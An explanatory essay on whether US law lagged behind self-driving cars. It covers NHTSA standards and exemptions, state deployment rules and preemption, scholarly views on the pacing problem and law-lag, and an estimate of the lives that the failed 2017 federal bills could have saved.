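# Did regulation lag behind self-driving cars? The record, and its use in AI lobbying

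## What the claim says, and who regulates a driverless car

Self-driving cars use cameras, other sensors and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. Nevada passed the first law about them in June 2011. By 2026 companies were running taxis with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and several other American cities. Over those fifteen years, the cars became a favorite example of the broader claim that technology moves faster than the law. Scholars call this the pacing problem, and politicians and lobbyists make the same claim without using that term.

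Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce and transportation committee, told a hearing in February 2026 that automated vehicles were already on the road while Congress "has failed to establish a clear federal framework" for them (Insurance Journal, *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades*, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, says these vehicles are hard to regulate "due to the pace of innovation" (*Highly automated vehicles*, 2026).

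Remarks like these leave it unclear who loses when the law is slow. It can be people on the road, who are harmed before there is a rule that would have prevented or exposed the harm (late protection). It can also be a company and its would-be passengers, who have to wait for the law to allow a working vehicle (late permission).

Both kinds appear in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an announcement that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, made on July 30, 2026. NHTSA promised to speed up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, meaning rules on how well the system has to drive. A three-year, $5 million project with an engineering consortium is to gather the data. Companies were already selling driverless rides, so if anyone has been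 harmed in a way that such a standard would have prevented, protection came late. NHTSA also gave Zoox, which Amazon owns, permission to run its robotaxi commercially. The Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and federal standards assume that a car has both. This is a case of late permission because an existing rule stood in the way.

The two complaints call for opposite remedies. People who think protection comes too late want rules sooner, while people who think permission comes too late want old rules repealed or waivers granted faster. Someone can agree that "the law lags" without supporting either remedy.

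The usual claim leaves out a third possibility, early permission, in which the law allows something before anyone can do it. When Nevada's legislature acted in 2011, the self-driving cars on public roads were prototypes with people in them, and the state's regulations later required two people in the car during tests.

### The levels of automation

The term "self-driving" covers very different vehicles. Regulators and companies mostly sort them on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, created by the engineering body SAE International. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes where each level stood in March 2026.

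| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives | Common |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed | Drives | Common |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed together | Supervises all the time | In private cars since the mid-2010s |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system reaches its limits | In a few models since 2021 |
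| 4 | Drives itself within set limits of place, weather or speed | Nothing, inside those limits | Taxi services in certain cities |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing | Does not exist commercially |

The level describes what engineers designed the system to do, not who is in the car. A company developing a Level 4 vehicle normally tests it first with a safety driver, who can take over. Legally, such a car is not very unusual. It has a licensed human in the front seat whom a police officer can ticket and a court can hold responsible, and it has the ordinary controls that person needs.

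The old rules stop fitting once a car has no safety driver. Traffic law has no obvious driver to regulate, licensing law has nobody to license, and a federal standard may still require a steering wheel even if the car doesn't need one. The main test of whether the law was late is therefore how it handled Level 4 cars without a safety driver. A statute that let companies test with a human at the wheel shows little about whether the law was ready for cars without one. The same is true of systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which came to market as a Level 2 system and still relies on a human driver. Much of the public argument about "self-driving" nevertheless concerns Autopilot.

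### Federal rules for the vehicle

American law divides the subject. The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product, and the states regulate its use on the road.

The federal role dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under that act, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, dozens of rules on features such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Federal law prohibits making for sale, or selling, a vehicle that does not meet them.

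In the United States, no federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and attaches a permanent label to each one. It may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false. In Britain and Germany, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it in large numbers.

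NHTSA has no standard for how well a car drives itself. A company can therefore add sensors and software to an ordinary certified car and put it on the road without federal permission, even with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as the steering wheel, pedals and other required equipment still work. Most Level 4 services so far have taken this route, according to the Congressional Research Service. Any permission they need comes from state or local governments. Federal permission matters for vehicles purpose-built without driver controls.

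NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, but it can investigate suspected defects and require recalls. An investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months, and a software recall may be an over-the-air update. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 444 vehicles over a software error in February 2024. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 that August, and NHTSA closed an investigation into them. Since 2021, companies have also had to report crashes to NHTSA when an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

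GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that this leaves little or no gap. Detailed standards take a long time to produce. NHTSA first asked for comment on safety rules for electric vehicles in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. If a test procedure for software that changes weekly took that long, it would freeze the technology or fail to cover it. Recalls, by contrast, apply to any unsafe vehicle, however new, and the agency does not have to wait until somebody is hurt.

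That is a good answer to the charge that driverless cars operate outside the law, but a weaker one to the charge that protection comes late, because a recall corrects a flaw that somebody has already found in vehicles already on the street. The commentary also concedes that regulation can delay new technology. Its example is camera systems that replace side mirrors, which had been on sale in Europe since 2016 but were still held up by a US mirror standard six years later.

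### State rules for the road

States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance requirements, so most of the rules on whether a driverless car may carry passengers down a given street are state rules. States usually regulate testing (trial operation by the developer) separately from deployment (operation for the public).

According to the July 2026 IIHS table, 28 states allow deployment in some form. Three of them allow it only for limited uses: Louisiana for commercial motor vehicles, Michigan for on-demand networks, and Virginia for a pilot of protective trucks at road works. Eight more states and the District of Columbia provide only for testing. Fourteen have no law, regulation or policy specific to deployment or testing. The Congressional Research Service counts 43 states with legislation on automated vehicles, a higher figure because it includes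 any statute related to the subject.

Even among the permissive states, the terms differ a good deal. Arizona requires no licensed driver and no more insurance than an ordinary car carries. California also allows an empty driver's seat, but requires at least $5 million in coverage. Kansas requires a licensed driver on board for the first twelve months, except in vehicles that have no manual controls or carry no people. Massachusetts allows only testing, and requires a licensed driver in the vehicle and, among other policies, $10 million of umbrella coverage.

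Lobbyists call this variety a patchwork. At the February 2026 Senate hearing, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy complained about the uncertainty it creates and asked for one approach across all fifty states (The Washington Times, 2026). Two insurance trade associations argued in statements to the same hearing that states should keep a role.

### Exemptions and preemption

A company whose vehicle cannot meet a federal standard has a few legal ways to put it on the road. Since December 2015, manufacturers have been allowed to operate noncomplying vehicles on the road solely for testing, if they do not sell them afterwards. But the U.S. Code limits this to companies that had already made and distributed certified vehicles in the United States when Congress passed the provision, so established carmakers qualified but newcomers from the software industry did not. Importers could get a separate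 exemption for noncommercial use, which covered 347 automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024. NHTSA has since opened that program to American-built vehicles.

For commercial use the route is the general exemption, often called Part 555 after the regulation that implements it. NHTSA may grant one if it finds that the exemption serves the public interest and that the application meets one of four grounds:

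- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or evaluate a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of ordinary vehicles.

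Only companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can seek an exemption on the hardship ground, which lasts up to three years. An exemption on any of the other three grounds lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any twelve months. A robotaxi company relying on equal safety, as Zoox did, can therefore build at most 5,000 vehicles before it must seek renewal. That is enough to run a service in several cities, but far too few for a mass-market car.

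NHTSA publishes a notice of the application, invites comment, and then publishes its decision with reasons. It can attach conditions, and under its 2026 *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, it plans to adjust those conditions as a vehicle's abilities grow. Zoox has to keep trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles out of bad weather and be able to halt the whole fleet on NHTSA's order, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

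Few companies have obtained an exemption. As of March 2026, NHTSA had granted one general exemption for an automated vehicle, to the delivery company Nuro in 2020 for a low-speed design. Zoox's exemption was the first for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. Cruise planned a vehicle of that kind, the Origin, but never received an exemption for it. The Department of Transportation has accepted part of the complaint. A June 2025 NHTSA announcement described the process as "rightly criticized for taking years."

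Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines which vehicle rules states may make. Under the U.S. Code, where a federal vehicle standard is in force, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. A state cannot, for example, write a different rule on the mirrors a new car must have. This provision displaces state law only where NHTSA has set a standard, and meeting that standard does not protect a company from an ordinary lawsuit. Since there is no federal standard for automated driving, states have had wide room to decide who may operate a driverless car and on what terms.

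Industry would like Congress to give states less room to regulate. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states from prohibiting the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker has developed a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo supported it and unions opposed it. The House committee left it out of its transportation package that spring. By August the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy group, thought passage unlikely in the current session, according to its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

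### A test by dates

The law cannot be early or late as a whole, because it involves so many separate permissions. A company may need one permission to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, a third to charge the public for rides, and a federal exemption to leave out the steering wheel. It makes sense to judge each permission separately, by comparing the date it became available with the date a company was first ready to use it. The permission was early if it was available before any company was ready, and late if a company was ready first. For a protective rule, the dates to compare are the day the rule took effect and the day the harm it addresses first occurred.

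Zoox is an example of permission coming late. It launched in Las Vegas in September 2025 without a general exemption, and NHTSA did not allow commercial service until July 30, 2026. Its vehicle could therefore carry passengers at least ten months before the law let the company run it as a business. However, a small service in one city does not prove that Zoox was ready to put thousands of vehicles on the road.

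The date when the law first allowed driverless cars is usually easy to find, because statutes, permits and exemptions carry dates. The date when the cars were ready is harder to establish. Companies do not announce the day their software became good enough, and a company lobbying to change the law has an incentive to say it is ready now. The best evidence is what companies do where driverless cars are already legal. If a company already runs them in Arizona, a state that still requires a safety driver may well be holding it back. If a state has allowed them for years and none has appeared, companies were probably not waiting for the law to change.

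Dates can still mislead, because a hostile or uncertain legal climate may discourage a company from ever building a vehicle, leaving no date of readiness to compare.

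## Why many scholars say law cannot keep up, and why others call that a story

Comparing dates shows whether one permission or one rule came late. Scholars of the pacing problem make the broader claim that law nearly always falls behind a fast-moving technology, for reasons that have little to do with any single statute or official. Their critics answer that this account leaves out how much governments and courts do to bring a technology about, and that some of the people who repeat it benefit from it. Both sides write mostly about other subjects, such as biotechnology, ride-hailing and lately AI, so their claims need some adapting before they can be checked against the record on cars.

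### Why law might fall behind

The sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea that law cannot keep up with technology its academic form in the 1920s. He argued that institutions change at different speeds, so the slower ones fall out of step with the faster ones. Sheila Jasanoff, who directs Harvard's program in science and technology studies, writes in *Making Order* (2007) that Ogburn believed society could innovate, as technology did, but still treated science and technology as the main drivers of social change. In 1933 he told President Hoover that irregular change was the chief source of social problems.

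David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, which people could see and deal with. Nobody could yet foresee the larger consequences with enough confidence to act on them.

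Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised decision makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse. NHTSA's plan to adjust an exemption's conditions as a vehicle's abilities grow takes a similar approach.

Collingridge's dilemma often appears alongside the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) discusses both, and defines the pacing problem as "the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change." The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma comes from ignorance and would remain however quickly parliaments acted.

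In a 2011 volume he co-edited, the American law professor Gary Marchant argued that many legal frameworks assume society and technology stand still, and that the institutions that could update them have grown slower. A legislature can attend to only a few subjects in a session, and the basic federal statute on vehicle safety is sixty years old. An agency has to propose a rule, take comments, analyze costs and defend the rule in court. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, describes how this procedure has piled up until agencies avoid making rules at all, a condition lawyers call ossification. NHTSA's nineteen years on a standard for electric vehicles are a fair example. Courts can act without a majority in Congress, but they can rule only on the disputes that litigants bring, usually after an injury, and they reason from precedent.

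The claim that "the law" falls behind can refer to several problems. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, sorted them into four kinds in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). New conduct may require a new rule. Lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies. An old rule may cover conduct its drafters never had in mind, or miss conduct they would have wanted to cover. Or the reason for a rule may have disappeared.

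Driverless cars offer an example of each. No federal standard covers how well the software drives. In a traffic code that assumes a driver, it may be unclear who the driver is. The steering-wheel requirement applied to Zoox's vehicle, which was designed without one. A mirror standard serves little purpose in a vehicle that nobody steers. Calling all four "lag" fails to distinguish delay in protecting people from delay in permitting the vehicles.

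The argument that technology moves too fast for law is most convincing where the technology is fast. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. Driverless cars spread far more slowly. Nevada passed a law on them in 2011, and fifteen years later driverless taxis ran in a limited number of cities. If law was late here, the pace of the technology is unlikely to be the whole reason.

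### A way to measure the delay

Writers on the pacing problem assert that law lags behind technology more often than they measure the lag. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) suggests how to measure it. Liu directs work on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) at a robotics institute in Shenzhen. Using examples from factories and warehouses, he argues that firms may deploy such machines faster than governments can notice and respond to the effects. This lag worries him more than job losses do, because it determines whether governments catch any harm early enough to limit it.

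Liu separates three delays:

- Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected.

He would also track how often companies report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover. Without the last figure, a government that responds promptly to the few deployments it can see can look quick when it is far behind.

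He counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that measure, NHTSA's promise in July 2026 to speed up performance standards for automated driving does not qualify, but opening a formal investigation into a robotaxi company probably does. The agency will therefore look much slower if one counts standards rather than investigations.

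Liu wants governments to commit in advance to act when chosen measures cross a threshold. In his warehouse example, a review starts if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. It also starts if one platform controls more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. He calls these thresholds illustrative and has not tested them.

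Liu offers a method for finding a lag but so far reports no measured lag for any industry. He concedes that data on robots running general-purpose AI are thin, and that capital costs, safety certification and changes at each site may slow adoption of the machines whatever their software can do. Slower adoption would narrow the gap even if lawmakers did nothing.

### Opposite conclusions from the same diagnosis

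People who agree that law cannot keep up disagree about what to do. Some want government to act sooner. Liu proposes compulsory reporting by large users of robots and automatic funds for displaced workers, and says the aim is not to block deployment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called in 2023 for an AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration and said that "we need it yesterday." In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm quote him as a typical voice of that spring.

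Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favors light regulation, sees the same gap between law and technology but draws the opposite conclusion. *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), by Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Thierer, describes and largely defends soft law: guidance, voluntary standards, codes of conduct and other arrangements that set expectations without legal force. An agency can issue guidance in months and revise it the next year without a vote in Congress. NHTSA's voluntary guidance on automated driving is one example. Thierer also objects to policy that starts from "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios," a phrase Dickinson quotes. He has since urged Congress to preempt state AI laws.

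Soft law has critics on both sides. Dickinson, who wants less regulation, complains that guidance and informal enforcement avoid the public scrutiny that formal rules must undergo. Others suspect that companies use voluntary codes to delay binding ones. Of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI, at least 26 had ties to large technology companies, according to Doezema and Frahm, and the group's 2020 checklist for trustworthy AI was a self-assessment tool for companies.

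An older case gives that suspicion some support. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended safety guidelines for their own experiments on recombinant DNA. Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha write in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), in Issues in Science and Technology, that many American biomedical scientists regarded self-regulation as "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention." The tactic worked, and no national legislation followed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy, "and they were making it in private." The guidelines kept engineered organisms inside the laboratory, but the scientists had left deliberate release off the agenda, and it later became the subject of a worldwide fight over genetically modified crops.

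A third group wants to slow the technology rather than speed up the law. In 2015 a group of prominent biologists, some of whom had taken part in the Asilomar conference, proposed a worldwide moratorium on inheritable changes to the human genome. In a 2023 open letter that gathered some 30,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months so that policymakers could catch up, but the laboratories carried on.

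Which of these remedies people favor depends partly on the precedent they have in mind. Carvão and colleagues note that advocates of regulatory restraint point to the internet, which American policy shielded from regulation in the 1990s, while advocates of precaution point to social media, where they think the same hands-off approach failed.

### The law-lag narrative

Jasanoff calls the idea that law trails technology the law-lag narrative. The University of Oxford summarizes it as "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards" in its notice for her *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*. She thinks the narrative survives partly because of how lawyers talk. She points out that judges justify rulings by looking back to statutes and precedents, and risk trouble if they seem to be making law, so they tend to present new ideas as old ones. Scientists, by contrast, win prizes and patents for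 novelty. Science therefore looks like the side that changes, even when a court has done something new.

Jasanoff's example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a ruling on patents would no more deter researchers than "Canute could command the tides." But by allowing the patent, the justices recognized a new kind of property and so opened the way to new investment and research. Her alternative to law lag is co-production, the idea that law and technology shape each other. Courts help decide who profits from a technology, for instance. The California Supreme Court held that a patient had no property right in his cells, so the researchers who had turned them into a product did not have to share the proceeds.

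Jasanoff does not deny that law can be slow. In *Serviceable Truths* (2015), she discusses a case in which the Supreme Court voted five to four against recognizing a prisoner's constitutional right to DNA testing after conviction. The technology existed and might have proved him innocent, but the majority worried about overthrowing an established system of criminal justice. Five justices chose that delay. The word "lag" tends to hide that judges or legislators can choose a delay, and that voters can argue with their choice.

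Doezema and Frahm make the same complaint about AI, focusing on the role of governments. Since at least 2017, they write, governments have published AI strategies, offered tax breaks and paid for research. In May 2023, while politicians professed surprise at ChatGPT, the US National Science Foundation announced a $140 million investment in seven new AI institutes. Germany's economics minister had described his country's program as "getting the horse-power generated by research onto the roads." Self-driving cars have a similar history. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held driverless races in 2004, 2005 and 2007, and Google hired its first self-driving engineers largely from the teams that did well in them.

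This is good evidence that AI did not catch governments by surprise, but weaker evidence against the claim that protection comes late, because a government can fund a technology for twenty years and still have no safety rule when the product reaches the street. Doezema and Frahm would reply that the missing rule was also a choice. For example, they criticized the EU's proposed AI Act for leaving general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT out of its original scope. The version the EU adopted in 2024 does cover them. This could be law catching up, or a sign that lawmakers could have included such systems from the start.

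Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office under President Biden, argues in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025) that some companies create the gap between technology and law on purpose. Uber and Lyft entered cities that already had taxi rules and insisted that the rules did not apply to them because their apps made them a new kind of business. Utah ticketed their drivers until the companies met state requirements on insurance and background checks. On this view, the problem was less a lack of law than companies' failure to follow it. Nelson concludes that governance is part of innovation and that officials should start with existing laws. Her examples include the Federal Trade Commission's actions against companies that used AI tools to deceive people.

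Nelson concedes one point to the other side, that rules with fixed definitions may not suit AI systems that keep changing, unlike "relatively static technologies such as automobiles." She recommends issuing rules in numbered versions, like software, on the model of a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks. A driverless car whose maker updates it over the air also keeps changing, so the pacing problem still applies to it in a milder form.

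### The view that lawmakers act too early

Dickinson thinks legislators usually act too soon. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and the law stays in force after the fear has passed. His closest parallel to the driverless car is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope to show that his safety brake would hold. Three years later the Haughwout department store installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers preferred the stairs.

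Courts applied ordinary negligence law to the accidents that followed, and legislatures added special rules. In many states, nobody under eighteen could run an elevator faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson presents this history as comic, though his notes also mention more sensible statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors.

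Dickinson thinks general law can handle driverless cars as well. If a crash results from bad design or programming, the injured person can sue under product liability law. If a human supervisor was careless, negligence law applies. The difficult case is a crash caused by something in a neural network that nobody can trace to a mistake. He suggests that courts could then impose liability without proof of fault, or presume carelessness when that kind of accident seldom happens without it. In 2013 a federal judge let claims over sudden acceleration proceed against Toyota even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug.

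His case against special statutes rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the idea that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and that many of them have never been put into words. To regulate automated vehicles well, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, local roads, weather and driving habits, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience. They can't know all this, so a statute makes their guesses legally binding.

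Dickinson's argument is stronger as a case against premature rules than as a case for relying on the courts. A lawsuit compensates someone after an injury, and the prospect of one may make a company careful, but only if the company expects to lose. A negligence ruling also cannot waive a federal requirement for a steering wheel. Dickinson and the pacing scholars agree that agencies revise their rules slowly. Marchant sees this as the reason law falls behind, and Dickinson sees it as a reason not to write rules while the technology is young.

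### What would count as evidence

Each of these views predicts something different about the history of driverless cars.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal institutions are too slow for new technology | Officials wanted to prevent a harm and could not act in time | Rules were in force before the first driverless trips, or officials used existing powers promptly |
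| Early rules are blind and late rules are costly | Early rules aimed at the wrong danger, or a state could not restrict a service once riders relied on it | Early rules still fit years later, or a state restricted a running service with little trouble |
| Law and government help to make the technology | Statutes, public money or liability rules changed what companies built and where they ran it | Companies built the same vehicles and chose the same cities whatever the law was |
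| Companies create the gaps | Companies ignored a rule that applied to them, or fought one that would have | Companies asked for rules and officials failed to write them |
| Lawmakers act too early | Special statutes went unused or blocked working vehicles, and states without them did no worse | People suffered harms that general law could not reach, or companies needed a new statute before they could run |

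A single early permission is enough to refute the claim that law always follows technology. Co-production is much harder to refute because almost any history will contain some influence in both directions, so it is more useful to ask how large the influence was. For instance, Google's part in writing the first state rules matters more if those rules changed what its competitors could do.

The hardest thing to establish is why a rule is missing. Officials may have been slow, lacked the knowledge to write it, chosen to wait or given in to a company, and the dates alone do not show which. Hearing records, draft rules and companies' own submissions sometimes do.

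## The case that regulation held driverless cars back and cost lives

More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary policy, hold Congress partly responsible. In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), they write that Congress considered two bills in 2017 that would each have set up a federal framework for automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act in the House and the AV START Act in the Senate, but neither became law. Nine years later, they write, only ten cities have authorized driverless cars, and people are still dying in crashes that human drivers cause.

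Frazier and Thierer do not blame the bills' opponents for all of those deaths, but they argue that delay has victims whom nobody can identify. Regulators who let a dangerous product onto the market will hear from the people it hurts. They will not hear from the victims of keeping a safer product off the market, because nobody can say which of the people killed by drunk or tired drivers would have lived. Frazier and Thierer call this an "invisible graveyard." They think delay also slows the technology, since cars that stay off the road collect no driving data. They borrow this argument from J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Where Is My Flying Car?* blames regulation and lawsuits for cutting short the learning curve in nuclear power and personal aviation.

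Two think tanks had already made the case at greater length. In *Autonomous Now*, written for the Manhattan Institute, McGillis (2023) argued that every year of artificial delay exposes people to a higher risk of injury or death. He blamed the delay largely on status quo bias, with people accepting the risk from human drivers because they are used to it. In a 2023 American Automobile Association survey, 68% of Americans said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles. In *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Heritage Foundation report, Loyola (2025) put more of the blame on unions, trial lawyers and the Biden administration, and warned that China was moving faster.

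Both men rely on a federal finding that human error accounts for 94% of crashes. The figure counts crashes in which the driver was recorded as the immediate reason for the last critical event beforehand. A dark road or a badly designed junction often contributes as well, so the figure does not mean that a computer would have avoided 94% of crashes. Waymo's record is better evidence of what the cars can do, though it was not available in 2017.

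### What the 2017 bills would have changed

A company needs an exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel, and the bills would have raised the limit on how many vehicles exemptions could cover. The House bill would have raised it in steps from 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer to 100,000. McGillis puts the Senate bill's limit at at least 80,000, while Loyola gives 100,000 for both bills. Either limit would have let a company plan a factory around such a vehicle.

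They would also have extended preemption to the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles, even though NHTSA had no standard for automated driving. States would have kept authority over registration, licensing and traffic law.

That division is harder to apply to a car that drives itself. Whether the software pulls over for an ambulance is a matter of both vehicle performance and traffic law. If a state made a robotaxi pass a road test, as it does new drivers, a company could argue that the state was regulating performance and calling it licensing.

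The House bill offered some protection in return. NHTSA would have had to publish a plan for new safety rules and require makers to certify that they had assessed their vehicles' safety. The Senate bill would have created an expert committee with up to five years to recommend standards, which NHTSA would then have considered. If Congress had passed it in 2018, the recommendations might have arrived as late as 2023, with rulemaking still to come. States would have lost their power to regulate vehicle performance years before any federal rule replaced it.

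### Who opposed them

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, and a Senate committee approved AV START the same year. The full Senate never took up AV START, and both bills died in 2018. Loyola attributes the failure to disputes over preemption, arbitration and trucks.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, opposed the larger exemptions and any clause that would force injured people into private arbitration. Carney's opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) calls the lawyers the biggest obstacle to safer cars and says they profit from crashes. The lawyers do have money at stake in product liability suits, but Dickinson and other critics of special statutes expect those suits to police driverless cars, and arbitration would take many of the suits out of open court.

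The Teamsters union wanted a human operator in every automated vehicle, which would have removed most of the reason to build one. The National Society of Professional Engineers thought more exemptions would put vehicles on the road too early. Safety groups warned that the bills "would undermine critical state and local responsibilities related to highway safety" and turn the public into crash test dummies.

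Frazier and Thierer call these objections "rubbish." They say the bills left states free to regulate road safety mostly as before, and could have gone further by dealing with overly restrictive state and local rules. This answers the charge that Congress was about to strip the states of their powers, but it weakens the claim that the bills would have spread driverless cars across the country. If a state could still have required a person in the driver's seat, the bills would not have opened that state to driverless cars.

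The remaining federal barrier, the exemption limit, did not restrict Waymo, which has run most of the service with ordinary cars that need no exemption. Loyola mistakenly writes that all Level 4 vehicles operate under numerically limited testing exemptions, which makes the federal barrier look much larger than it was. The ten cities are also a poor measure of how restrictive the law is, because more than half the states allow deployment, and a 2017 Texas law forbids cities from adding their own requirements.

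### How many lives?

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). NHTSA estimated that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven.

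At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 270 million miles would have caused about 3.2 deaths. At the higher 2022 rate of roughly 1.3, they would have caused about 3.6. If Waymo's cars prevent deaths in the same proportion as injury crashes, they have saved about three lives in the company's whole history. Even if the 2017 bills had brought all those miles forward, so that Waymo had finished them by the end of 2024, the cars would still have saved about three lives out of 278,000.

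A fleet would have to be far larger to prevent 393 deaths, or 1% of a year's total. The estimate relies on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million miles with human drivers | 1.20 | Rural roads are deadlier than the city streets where robotaxis mostly run |
| Share of deaths that driverless cars prevent | 82% | Waymo measured injury crashes, and deaths may not fall in step |
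| Miles per car per year | 50,000, or 137 a day | Cars spend time charging, parked or in repair |
| Human driving replaced by each driverless mile | One mile | Robotaxis drive empty between fares, and cheap rides create new trips |

On these numbers, every 100 million driverless miles prevent 0.98 deaths, so preventing 393 deaths a year takes about 40 billion miles a year. That is 1.2% of all American driving and nearly 150 times as many miles as Waymo had driven in total. At 50,000 miles a year each, it would take 800,000 cars. In April 2025, Loyola counted a few thousand Level 4 vehicles on the road.

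Most of the errors in the table would make the necessary fleet bigger, but it could be smaller if driverless cars replaced especially dangerous driving. Taxis carry drunk people home, and a mile that a drunk person would have driven is much more dangerous than the average mile. If driverless cars replaced miles with ten times the average risk, 80,000 cars would be enough, but a whole fleet is unlikely to replace miles that dangerous. McGillis cites a 2021 study by Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, who credit Uber with preventing 214 alcohol-related traffic deaths in 2019. That was about 0.6% of the year's road deaths, and preventing them took a nationwide ride-hailing network.

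A generous estimate of what the 2017 bills could have achieved assumes that the House bill became law and that, from 2019, one company built 100,000 driverless cars a year, the most the bill would ever have allowed. It also assumes that each year's cars were on the road from January and drove as well as Waymo's do now. By the end of 2024, they would have covered 105 billion miles and prevented about 1,000 deaths, or 0.4% of the total that Frazier and Thierer cite. Three such companies would have prevented about 1%. A thousand lives is a great many, but the estimate depends on the software of 2026 having existed in 2019.

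The argument applies better to the years ahead. Once companies can build 800,000 cars that drive as well as Waymo's, a rule that delays them for a year without good reason will lead to nearly 400 more deaths.

### What anyone could know in 2017

Frazier and Thierer write that Congress passed up its chance despite clear evidence that automated vehicles were already safer than the average driver in many settings, but that evidence did not exist yet. In November 2022, Cruise published a report on its first million driverless miles, and Waymo did the same in February 2023. In July 2023, McGillis, who favored faster deployment, wrote that nobody had published a comprehensive study of Level 4 collision risk.

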